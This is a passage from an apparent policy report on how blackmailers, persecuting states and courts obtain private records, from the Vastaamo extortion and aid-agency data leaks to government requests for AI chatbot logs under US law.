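In autumn 2020 the blackmailer demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from Vastaamo and published batches of patients' records to pressure it. When the company did not pay, he wrote to the patients. He gave each of them 24 hours to send €200 in bitcoin. After that the demand rose to €500, and he threatened to publish the notes of anyone who still refused. At about the same time, the whole database appeared online, apparently because he had uploaded it by mistake.

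A Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki in April 2024 and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. He denied the crimes and appealed. The blackmail exposed tens of thousands of people but made little money. The charges included more than 20,000 attempted extortions of patients and 20 completed ones, so about one victim in a thousand is known to have paid. At the opening price of €200, those 20 payments would have come to €4,000.

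Vastaamo is the best-documented of these cases, with a police investigation, a public trial and thousands of identified victims. It happened in a rich democracy with strict privacy law. Most of the patients had no state or armed group looking for them, but a patient with an abusive former partner had to wonder whether that partner had downloaded the file.

### How a transcript puts pressure on someone

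Blackmailers and police officers used these records in much the same way. First they had to connect the text to a person, which the Telegram IDs and identity numbers made easy. Then they let the person know they had the records. Yegorov saw his photos on an investigator's desk, and Vastaamo's patients received emails. They made their demands after that.

A transcript is harder to deny than a rumour because the person recognises their own words, and harder still if they can't remember exactly what else they wrote. When Kiryl's wife asked the officers why they were taking him, one asked him whether he had written to Hajun, and he could not remember. Someone in that position may confess to more than the record contains.

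A blackmailer's threat to publish loses its force once the records are public. After Vastaamo's full database appeared online, patients gained nothing by paying. But a state that threatens to prosecute can make the same threat again next year, because it keeps the file and nobody can force it to honour a verbal promise. Paying can even make things worse if an investigator treats it as an admission.

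Whoever holds the messages can also make demands of people who did not write them. Relatives in Belarus came up with the "charity" money, and Matolka closed his project. Mariam's message would give an adversary several people to threaten or pressure. Without publishing anything, her husband could tell her that he knew about the driver and would report him unless she came home. Her home state could use what she wrote about her brother to make him stop writing, or use his safety to make her inform on other exiles. These examples are invented, but they require only techniques that the Belarusian police and the Vastaamo blackmailer had.

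An adversary can use even a very short text against someone. One message cost a man several thousand dollars, and pressing "start" was enough to bring the police to Peramoha's users. Reducing chat records to a phone number and a date would have helped Vastaamo's patients a great deal but the Belarusians much less.

### How common is it?

In all of these cases, people were writing to other people, or to software that only collected their messages for humans to read. None of the cases shows a state using the logs of an AI model against a refugee, an abuse survivor or a dissident. Prosecutors have used ChatGPT conversations in ordinary US criminal trials, so using such logs is technically and legally possible. If a persecuting state has done the same, a closed treason trial or an unexplained arrest could easily hide it, and a Belarusian indictment might refer to the logs only as "correspondence".

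An AI chatbot's records could leak the way Hajun's did, though a state might not try as hard to get them. An aid agency's vendor also stores messages alongside account identifiers, and a forgotten login can expose its log too. But the Belarusian government regarded Hajun's contributors as spies for the other side in a war. It would probably spend less effort on someone who asked how to renew a passport, unless it already wanted that person.

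The cases also can't show how often private conversations are used against the people who had them. Nobody outside the security services seems to know how many people wrote to the Hajun bot. Kiryl saw a figure of tens of thousands of messages in his case file, and a note that the authorities had sorted senders by how many they had sent. Viasna's 242 confirmed defendants would be about 5% of the senders if 5,000 people had written, but only about 1% if 20,000 had. The cases also leave out services whose records never leaked, because those don't make the news.

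Reporting is also skewed in the other direction. Kiryl could speak because he had escaped, and Yegorov because Belarus had released him. People still in prison mostly can't speak, and a woman whose husband quotes her messages back to her at home may never tell anyone. The man who paid for one message has a strong reason to keep quiet, since he was paying partly for silence.

A random sample of case files would show how often this happens better than another hundred individual stories would. Asylum lawyers in one country could, with their clients' permission, check several hundred randomly chosen refusals and deportations for any use of a chat or counselling record. If they found none in 300 files, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. The files would not show cases in which an official read a chat and then relied on other evidence, so the lawyers would also have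 to ask clients what interrogators and interviewers seemed to know.

Operators also hold evidence that would help answer this question. An aid agency could report every breach and every official request, along with how many users were affected and how many it serves. AI companies could break down government requests by country and type of offence, which would show whether any came from states that persecute the people they ask about. Shelters could ask new arrivals whether a partner had read their chats and what he did with them. None of this would work inside Belarus, where even Viasna can no longer see the court lists.

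## Has data held by aid agencies reached persecutors?

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh gave Myanmar's government the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees who had fled persecution there. Many of the details came from UNHCR. Hackers, armed groups and careless officials have taken or exposed other people's records, but it is much harder to establish what happened to those people afterwards.

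To prove that a record hurt someone, an investigator has to show that an adversary obtained it, that the person was harmed and that the record contributed to the harm. Belarusian prosecutors provided evidence of all three when they charged people over messages to the Belaruski Hajun bot. Such clear evidence rarely exists for aid data, and people can easily confuse what an adversary could do with the data with what it did.

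### Theft from the ICRC

Restoring Family Links, a Red Cross and Red Crescent service, searches for people whom war, disaster or migration has separated from their families. It keeps files on missing people, the relatives looking for them and people in detention. In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into the servers that held these files. The hackers could read the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, supplied by at least 60 national societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

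The ICRC (2022) reports that it had failed to install a patch for a critical flaw in its login software. The hackers entered through that flaw on 9 November 2021. They then installed tools that let them pose as legitimate users and administrators, so they could read the files despite the encryption. They had written some of their code specifically for these servers, and most of it got past the anti-malware software. The ICRC noticed them only after installing a better detection system, and it confirmed the breach 70 days after they entered.

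The ICRC presumes that the hackers copied the data. By June 2022 it had received no ransom demand and knew of no publication or sale. It has declined to guess who was responsible, but The Soufan Center (2022), a US research organisation, thought it might have been a state or a state-backed group. If so, the lack of a ransom demand or known leak is not very reassuring, because a government looking for a detainee's relatives, unlike a blackmailer, would want to hide that it had the data.

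The shutdown certainly caused harm. The Red Cross and Red Crescent had been reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families, and the ICRC had to take the service's systems offline. They were still offline on 25 February, according to the British Red Cross' *Statement on International Committee of the Red Cross cyber attack* (2022). At that rate, a complete halt for those five weeks would have delayed about 440 reunions, but staff looked for workarounds, so the real number was probably lower.

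Faster patching and better monitoring might have stopped this theft, and keeping these servers separate from the rest of the network limited it. Deleting the files early would have defeated their purpose, since a family may search for someone for decades. The ICRC also needed contact details to warn people, and staff sometimes travelled to remote communities to do so. A chatbot operator that discards phone numbers couldn't warn its users after a theft, but the thief wouldn't get their numbers.

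### Handover of the Rohingya register

In June 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering Rohingya refugees. Refugees gave fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of their families and home villages, and received a "Smart Card" that they needed to get food, health care and other aid. UNHCR passed much of the data to Bangladesh, and Bangladesh sent lists of refugees to Myanmar so that officials there could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that the lists from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints.

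Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, along with 20 aid workers, journalists and others who had observed or taken part in the registration. All but one of the refugees said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the Smart Card without mentioning that Myanmar might get their data. Staff gave them a receipt in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of the three noticed on his way home that somebody had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar, though nobody had asked him. The one man whom staff had asked about sharing his data said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

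UNHCR denied breaking its rules. It said staff had asked each person two questions, one about sharing data with partners in Bangladesh and one about sharing it with Myanmar, and that people who said no to the second still got a card. It said the vast majority agreed, but did not say how many refused. It also argued that the data protected the refugees' right to go home, because most had no papers proving they came from Myanmar. It accepted that some people might have understood the process better with a fuller explanation.

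The interviews can't show what share of all Rohingya refugees consented. Myanmar had cleared only about 5% of the names it received, but 21 of the 24 people interviewed were on lists of people it had cleared for return, so Human Rights Watch must have looked for such people or found them through contacts. But some of its evidence doesn't depend on what refugees remembered two years later. UNHCR staff told the researchers that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. In September 2018, a UNHCR officer said on a Rohingya radio programme that the card had no connection with repatriation, though the officer also said that Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar. UNHCR also skipped the full data protection assessment that its own policy required.

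All 21 people cleared for return left their huts and hid in other camps. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut unless they went back. These people were harmed, and Human Rights Watch traces 12 of the 21 listings to UNHCR's data. An aid worker also described camp leaders trying to force families onto buses, but that was in November 2018, before the lists that used UNHCR's data.

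When Human Rights Watch published its findings in 2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps back to Myanmar, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees or their relatives. One man was still afraid because Myanmar had cleared him for return but also listed him as a suspected member of an armed group. He thought it might have cleared him in order to arrest him. The army that seized power in Myanmar in February 2021 inherited the lists, and UNHCR cannot get them back.

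UNHCR gave Bangladesh the data under a signed agreement, so better security would not have prevented any of this. Human Rights Watch wants UNHCR to separate registration for aid from anything to do with return, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases, and to let people withdraw consent. This might have worked if UNHCR had insisted on it before the first refugee registered. Afterwards UNHCR had little control, and it said it could not even show Human Rights Watch the agreement without Bangladesh's permission.

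### Children's relatives in the United States

The best-documented harm comes from the United States, where one government agency passed data to another. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, whose shelter reported Kevin Euceda's therapy sessions, also checks the relatives who offer to take in migrant children. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it gave ICE more than 460,000 "leads" about children, these relatives and the people living with them. More than 12,000 people were arrested after such leads, according to internal government data reviewed by Kristina Cooke of Reuters.

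ICE did this before on a smaller scale. Over five months in 2018, it arrested 170 people who had come forward as sponsors, according to WSHU's *ICE arrests 170 undocumented immigrants in contentious info sharing program* (2018). That is 34 a month, compared with roughly 670 under the current programme, although the newer figure includes people who were not sponsors.

Over six months, Aurora, a house cleaner in Mississippi, gave documents and a DNA sample to the refugee office to get her six-year-old daughter out of a shelter. The day before the child's release, immigration agents came to Aurora's home, asked about the girl and told Aurora to report to an ICE office the following week. ICE detained both mother and daughter at that appointment. Aurora had no criminal record. While she was in detention, her landlord evicted her and threw out her belongings.

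In some cases, it is less clear whether the data led to an arrest. Marleny, a construction cleaner in Texas, gave the refugee office tax records and fingerprints to get her son Victor released. Two months after he came home, ICE agents arrested her and her partner at gunpoint. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, said the agents had a criminal search warrant for her "roommate", apparently meaning her partner, but would not say how they had found him. The evidence is stronger in another family's case. According to ICE documents obtained by The Texas Tribune, the refugee office helped agents find and arrest a person identified as Y.R., whose young niece and nephew had spent 400 days in the office's custody.

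DHS says it uses the leads to find children whom the government placed with unvetted sponsors, some with criminal records. The refugee office says it plays no role in apprehending children. Some of the 12,000 might have been arrested anyway, so the data doesn't show how many arrests the leads caused. Still, this is the only case here in which government records connect thousands of arrests to information from a welfare agency.

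Most of the people ICE deports are not going back to a persecutor, but *Lawsuit says U.S. immigration agencies illegally shared confidential information* (Riddle, 2026) reports an allegation that US officials told the Iranian government about detainees' asylum claims. Lawyers for an Iranian American legal group say the officials did this in monthly meetings with Iranian officials, held through Pakistan's embassy from March 2025. Some of the detainees had converted to Christianity or joined the 2022 protests against the Iranian government. According to the complaint, ICE also made detainees meet an Iranian official who knew details of their applications. DHS says the claim that it shared asylum records is false, and the lawsuit had only just begun in July 2026.

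ICE can also get data from Medicaid, a US health programme that used to tell people their information would not be used for immigration enforcement. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* reports that Medicaid's administrators received official permission in January 2026 to resume sharing data with ICE. A judge had limited what they could share, and 22 states were still challenging the policy.

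### Seizure in Yemen and Afghanistan

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls north Yemen, have taken computers directly from aid agencies. On 31 August 2025 they stormed UN buildings that housed UNICEF and the World Food Programme (WFP). They demanded a list of named staff, confiscated laptops and servers and searched employees' personal phones, according to *Yemen* (2025), a statement by the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies. They also filmed WFP staff and made them sign a promise to answer any summons. The Media Line's *Houthis Detain Dozens of UN Staff in Sana’a* reports that they took more phones, servers and computers that October. In January 2026 the UN said the Houthis had removed telecommunications equipment from at least six unstaffed offices, according to Reuters' *UN says Houthi seizure of telecom gear threatens Yemen aid* (2026).

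In February 2026 the Houthis held 73 UN staff, all Yemenis, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026). A World Food Programme worker had died in custody a year earlier, and some families said the authorities had forced detained relatives to record confessions. The arrests don't show that the Houthis needed the agencies' data, because they could find these people at work.

The evidence is much thinner for people who received aid. None of these accounts describes the Houthis tracing anyone through a seized device. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Houthis Raid Company that Determines Aid Recipients in Yemen* comes closest. Unnamed sources told the Saudi-owned newspaper that the Houthis had taken every device holding information about displaced people from a firm that checked who qualified for aid. The sources thought the Houthis wanted to stop the checks, since Yemen's rival government had alleged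 that food and cash were being claimed under a million invented names in Houthi areas. If so, the Houthis may have seized the data to protect the diversion of aid, without intending to hunt anyone listed in it.

Where data is stored matters in a raid. Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid* describes a plan under which the WFP would store biometric data from Houthi areas in a server room inside Yemen, because the Houthis resisted biometric registration. Nobody has said publicly whether any seized server held such data. If the agency encrypts its data and keeps the keys abroad, raiders who seize a server can't read it. Local staff shouldn't be able to unlock the data either, because raiders could force them to. These measures protect the staff less well than the data, because raiders may not believe that the staff can't unlock it.

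When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, they gained control of databases from digital identity and payroll systems that Western governments had paid for. The systems contained iris scans, fingerprints, home addresses and the names of relatives. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* concluded in March 2022 that the Taliban "may have already used the data in some cases". Human Rights Watch also acknowledged that the Taliban might not have access to one of the payroll systems.

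The evidence from individual cases is also ambiguous. The Taliban held a former military commander for 12 days and took his fingerprints but found no match, according to Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear*. They were clearly trying to identify people by their fingerprints, but they may not have had a working database. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites earlier reports, from 2016 and 2017, that Taliban fighters stopped buses, scanned the passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. It is not clear where the fighters got the data.

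### A spreadsheet sent by mistake

In February 2022 someone at Britain's Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to a contact outside government. It seemed to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because they had worked with its forces, but it contained personal details from more than 18,500 applications. Nobody at the ministry realised until August 2023, when part of it appeared in a Facebook group, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy, say MPs* (2026).

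The government obtained a superinjunction, a court order that bans reporting on both a matter and the order itself. It lasted until July 2025. Meanwhile, the government created a secret resettlement route and offered places to an estimated 7,355 people (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*).

In early 2025, Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, reviewed for the ministry the danger posed by the spreadsheet. He had no indication that the Taliban held it but assumed they might get it. He concluded that the Taliban already had so much information that the spreadsheet was unlikely to be what made them act against someone. He explained his reasoning to MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan data breach and resettlement schemes* (2026). Charities and UN staff had told him about killings but could rarely give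 the motive, which might be a family feud. Only one witness, Person A, described a campaign of revenge, and Rimmer could not corroborate this.

A survey of 350 Afghans by the charity Refugee Legal Support and researchers at Lancaster and York universities suggests otherwise. The ministry had told 231 of them that their data had leaked. Of these, 200 reported risks to themselves or threats to their families, according to Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak*. According to Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach*, 49 respondents said that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak. These reports do not establish that the leak caused 49 deaths, because two people may have described the same killing and few relatives could know how the Taliban had chosen a victim. People in serious trouble may also have been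 more likely to answer a legal charity's survey.

Rimmer's evidence has a serious gap of its own. Because of the superinjunction, some of the people he consulted outside government did not know about the leak, so they could tell him about a killing but could not connect it to the spreadsheet. He also did not separately assess groups of applicants, such as drivers and mechanics, about whom the Taliban may have known less than about soldiers.

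Both he and the survey's respondents could be right. If the Taliban already had the names behind 95% of the applications, the leak would change little for most people but still expose those behind the other 925 applications.

Former Afghan soldiers are killed so often that it is very difficult to tell whether leaked data led to a particular death. The Independent and Lighthouse Reports found that more than 100 former members of the Afghan forces had been killed since 2023. One victim, Haidari, was a known supporter of American troops. *Despite Taliban amnesty declaration, killings of US allies persist* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Taliban captured him within months of the US withdrawal, tortured him for 40 days, and shot him in front of his family in 2024. The Taliban had known who he was for years, but if his name had also appeared on a leaked list, people could easily have blamed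 the leak for his death.

Secrecy may have added to the danger. When the ministry told people about the leak, it advised them to hide their social media profiles and use a VPN, which conceals a user's internet address. Sara de Jong, a York professor who worked on the survey, told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025) hearing that people were outraged to receive this advice 22 months late. The government had kept the leak secret because it feared publicity would send the Taliban looking for the data. Warning each applicant privately might have avoided some of that risk, but with thousands of recipients, the warning would probably have soon become public.

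The news site Afghan Paper, citing the Daily Mail, reports that the ministry confirmed 49 separate leaks of Afghan applicants' data between 2021 and 2025. *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time* (Rahmati, 2026) reported another in August 2026. The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, had exposed details of people who had been waiting in Pakistan for flights to Britain. All of them had reached Britain by then, and the British government judged the risk to be low.

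The table separates what the evidence establishes from what people fear or allege.

| Case and route | Established harm | Feared or alleged harm | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, theft | Family tracing disrupted | Use of the data to find detainees or their relatives | Prompt patching, earlier detection |
| Rohingya register, handover | Refugees went into hiding | Forced return, arrest in Myanmar | Separate databases, a real choice to refuse |
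| US sponsors, handover | Arrests after tips from the refugee office | Deportation into danger | A legal ban that the next government cannot easily remove |
| Iranian asylum claims, alleged handover | None proven in court | Iran punishes people for what they told US officials | Outside checks on what officials share |
| UN offices in Yemen, seizure | Equipment lost; staff detained, though not shown to be because of the data | Houthis trace people who received aid | Keys outside the country |
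| Afghan biometrics, seizure | Taliban attempts to identify people | Killings based on the databases | Smaller databases, a tested plan for destroying them |
| British spreadsheet, error | Distress, years of uncertainty | Killings and threats because of the leak | Software that blocks bulk exports |

### From registration files to conversations

Most of these records were registration data, which would be much more useful than chat logs to a government that wants to list every Rohingya refugee. A register covers nearly everyone in a camp, because people have to register to get food. It records the same details in the same format for each person, so officials can match it against their own lists, and its fingerprints stay valid for life. A chatbot's log covers only the people who wrote to it, some of whom gave a false name or borrowed a phone.

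The chat log would be more useful than the register to someone who already has a name and wants to know what that person did. Myanmar's government could learn a refugee's village and family from the register, but not who had helped him escape or what he planned to do next. Someone with both sets of data could also link them. A refugee who asks a chatbot why her food ration has stopped may well type in her card number, which can then be used to find her entry in the register.

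Two of the cases more closely resemble the disclosure of chat records. The ICRC acknowledged that people had trusted its tracing service with details of traumatic events, but it has confirmed only that the breach included personal data such as names, locations and contact details. An asylum application contains the applicant's own account of why they fled. If the Iranian allegation is true, a persecuting state received the kind of story Mariam typed into her chatbot from the officials deciding the applicant's claim.

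Chat logs could be exposed in much the same ways. A hacker who takes over an administrator's account at Mariam's chatbot vendor could read encrypted chats just as the ICRC's intruders read encrypted files, and legal immunity would not stop him. A reviewer who means to send a colleague 200 sample chats could attach the whole log by mistake. An agency could also hand its log to the host government, as UNHCR did with much of its Rohingya data. Raids are less of a threat if the log is stored in a foreign cloud, unless the raiders find a laptop that is still logged in.

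Chat operators have less need than aid agencies to keep data. The ICRC can't find a missing child without a file, and a refugee can't replace a lost card if nobody recorded her identity. But an operator can answer most questions about asylum without keeping the conversation, so the case for accepting these risks is weaker for chats, even though there is often little proof that leaked aid data has hurt people.

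### Evidence that would settle it

The American figures exist because officials recorded which arrests followed a tip and somebody let a journalist see the data. The Taliban and the Houthis are unlikely to keep such records or share them with journalists, so proven cases are a poor guide to where the harm is worst.

The British leak offers a better test, because people who applied after February 2022 can't have been on the spreadsheet. Researchers could compare how many of them were killed or detained with the number among people on the spreadsheet who had done similar work, counting only those still in Afghanistan. If 0.5% of such people would normally be killed over two years, researchers would expect about 25 deaths in a group of 5,000. Fifty deaths among 5,000 people on the spreadsheet would be hard to explain by chance, but 30 could easily be chance. They would also have to allow for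 the secret evacuations, since removing the people in most danger would make the leak look less harmful than it was.

Individual cases could provide stronger proof if a leaked file contained mistakes. If a Taliban interrogator repeated a wrong birth date that appeared only in the British spreadsheet, he or a colleague would almost certainly have seen the spreadsheet. An agency could prepare for a leak by adding a few invented people to its database, with phone numbers it controls. A call to one of those numbers would show that somebody was using a copy of the data, though not necessarily who.

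A clear excess of deaths among the people on the list would greatly strengthen the argument for keeping less data. If a large study found no difference, that would support Rimmer's view that the Taliban already had enough information, but it would be weak evidence about a persecutor that knows less about its targets. It also would not settle the question about conversations. Interviews by asylum lawyers could help answer that question, but only if an interrogator knew something the person had told only the chatbot. Mariam's route over the river would not be a good test, because her uncle and the driver also know it.

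## How often do courts and governments obtain chat records?

Legal orders are easier to count than thefts because some AI companies publish how many they receive. In the first half of 2026, governments asked OpenAI 146 times for what users had typed or its models had replied. That is very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it is up from 13 in the second half of 2024. Aid agencies and helplines, whose records may be more dangerous, rarely publish such figures.

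### When American police need a warrant

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so US law governs who can obtain many of the chats that people in other countries have with their models. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what companies that carry or store other people's messages may disclose. It protects the content of a message more strictly than the sender's name or email address, which police can usually get with a subpoena. But the original Act required a warrant for content only if the message was 180 days old or less.

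In 2010 a federal appeals court held, in United States v. Warshak, that people reasonably expect their email to stay private even when a company stores it, so police need a warrant to obtain it, however old it is. The decision binds courts in only four states, but large technology companies now commonly demand a warrant for content nationwide. OpenAI's policy on government requests also requires a warrant for content (OpenAI, 2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

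Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act, a law about messages, also covers conversations with a machine, though this is less obvious. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, although no human is at the other end. They have also counted search terms and answers typed into web forms as content. A prompt is much like a search term, and the model's reply reveals just as much about what the user wanted to know. The federal government seems to agree, since an agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok.

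Some lawyers are less certain. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 conference panel that thought the Act probably covers many chatbots but warned that a court could rule otherwise because its definitions are outdated. The panel also thought a user might have a weaker claim to privacy if her message passed through several companies' AI tools, because so many firms could see it. That should worry agencies whose bots, like the one Mariam's agency built, rely on a gateway, a routing firm, a vendor and a model provider.

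The Act also has a gap that matters more to her than to a ChatGPT user. It restricts companies that carry or store messages for others, but the agency received her message itself, and the recipient of a letter is generally free to show it to the police. An American prosecutor might therefore need a warrant to get her words from the model provider, but only a subpoena to get them from the agency.

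### What *Chatrie* changed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, an older rule, the amendment did not protect information people had given to a company, such as a bank. If that rule applied to chatbots, users would have to rely on the 1986 Act and the companies' own policies.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) makes that much less likely. Police had no suspect in a 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a warrant that made Google search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google found 19 devices. The police asked for more data on nine of them and eventually received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

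Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The majority held that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

A long conversation with a chatbot seems at least as private as a photograph. But the ruling concerns location and never mentions AI, so it doesn't settle the matter on its own. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, advise defence lawyers to combine it with Warshak, which concerned the content of messages. They consider the argument strong and expect their readers to use it in Florida, though neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court for Florida has ruled on prompts.

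*Chatrie* is less helpful against a warrant that starts from a prompt and seeks its author. Police would probably need a warrant for such a search, but the justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. Two justices would have found parts of it unconstitutional because the police could choose whose data to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The police had at first asked for further data on all 19 devices, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

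A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to cross a particular river would raise the same difficulty, because it would be based on a phrase, and a judge would have no reason to suspect most of the people who typed it. Suarez and Mieczkowski cite a 2024 appeals court decision that compared mass location warrants to the general warrants the Constitution forbids. They also cite Colorado's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2023 that judges must examine warrants for people's search terms with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching involves free expression. By the same reasoning, prompts should get even stronger protection, since people explain themselves to a chatbot in whole paragraphs.

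These rulings may come too late to help the person whose records the police obtained. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution but still admitted the evidence, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Even when a judge excludes records from a trial, officials have already read them.

Mariam may have no constitutional protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Mariam has never been to the United States, so she would probably have to rely on the 1986 Act and the provider's policy.

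### The Sherlock Holmes prompt

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI started from prompts. An undercover agent from US Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that shared child abuse images. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some of his prompts and its replies. According to heise's *Precedent*, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had got ChatGPT to write verses about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

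In 2025 the US government obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to find the account behind particular ChatGPT exchanges and hand over its owner's name, address, payment details and other conversations. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Forbes, which discovered the warrant in court records, reported that investigators did not appear to have needed the ChatGPT data to identify the man. He had told the undercover agent enough about his life, including that he had lived in Germany for seven years, for them to work out who he was. Heise's headline, however, credits the ChatGPT data with identifying him.

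Several news outlets called this a reverse warrant because it began with text instead of a name, but it was much narrower than the location searches. The agent had been talking to one suspect, and nobody else was likely to have typed those prompts and received those replies. Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was properly limited, but she worries that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that used a similar one. OpenAI requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which would give it grounds to refuse to provide such a list, but it has not said how it would apply that rule to a prompt that thousands of people have typed.

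The ability to trace a text to an account could be very dangerous for dissidents. Suppose an activist asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet about police torture, then prints the reply almost word for word, without a name. Police who find the leaflet could ask the company which account produced it without knowing anything else about the author. Changing the wording before printing would help only if the company couldn't search for similar texts.

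### What the counts show

The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, the newer totals in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and one report from Anthropic. Content requests are for prompts, replies and files. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payments.

| Company and period | Content requests | Requests that led to disclosure of content | Accounts affected by content requests | Non-content requests |
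|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 57 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 84 | 224 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | 620 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If each account belongs to one person, governments obtained the chats of about one user in 9.5 million during that half-year. This average includes hundreds of millions of people whom no government is looking for, so it is a poor guide to the risk for someone already under investigation.

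Content requests to OpenAI are also growing quickly. They rose almost sixfold in the year to late 2025, then nearly doubled in the next six months. If they kept doubling every six months, OpenAI would receive more than 2,300 in the first half of 2028. Three figures are too few to establish a trend, but requests for location data grew in a similar way. Google received its first warrant for location data from all the phones in an area in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants.

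Requests for names and other non-content data may endanger at-risk users more than requests for content. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed non-content data for 307 accounts, more than three times as many as in its content disclosures. Many of the non-content disclosures required only a subpoena. An official who sees an anonymous post that mentions using ChatGPT might only want to know who wrote it. Belarusian courts convicted people partly for contacting a bot, so an account name and a date could do serious harm there even without the messages.

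Companies don't always hand over data. Anthropic provided data in seven of its 20 non-content cases. Police can make emergency requests without a court order when someone's life may be in danger, and OpenAI disclosed data in one of the ten it received in late 2025. The companies weren't necessarily protecting users in the other cases, because some requests may have named an account that didn't exist or arrived without the right paperwork.

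Police can also ask a company to preserve an account's records while they apply for a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI's policy allows it to keep the data for 90 days and to extend that by another 90, so the police may still be able to obtain a chat that a user deletes after they have contacted the company.

### What the counts leave out

The table excludes secret national security demands, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. For late 2025, OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands and 0 to 249 accounts. The true number of accounts could be anywhere from zero to almost three times the 84 whose content OpenAI disclosed in response to ordinary requests. Anthropic reports its range a year late, and for 2024 it was 0 to 99. These demands matter particularly to refugees and exiled dissidents because Section 702 of the Foreign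 Intelligence Surveillance Act was written to let US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each person.

Ordinary criminal orders can also stay secret for years. In 2023 the Justice Department sought the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google challenged the demand in court, calling it "grossly overbroad". The public learned about the dispute only in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

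Police often find the conversations themselves, for instance by searching a phone, and don't need to ask an AI company for them, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Such a search would not appear in any company's report. The counts of government requests also leave out OpenAI's own referrals to the police.

The figures also omit orders to operators. If police in Mariam's host country demand the agency's log, the model provider may never hear about it. Companies that publish counts rarely say which countries the requests came from, what crimes the police were investigating or whether any of the users were seeking asylum. OpenAI's 146 content requests could therefore include several that concerned at-risk users, or none.

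### Lawsuits, privilege and family courts

An abusive husband can't get a warrant, but he can sue for custody and demand evidence. If he subpoenas OpenAI for his wife's chats, he may not get them. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Stored Communications Act may prohibit a provider from giving a user's messages to a private litigant. But the people in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records that they control, so his lawyer can ask her for the chats. If she deletes them after that, a judge may penalise her for destroying evidence.

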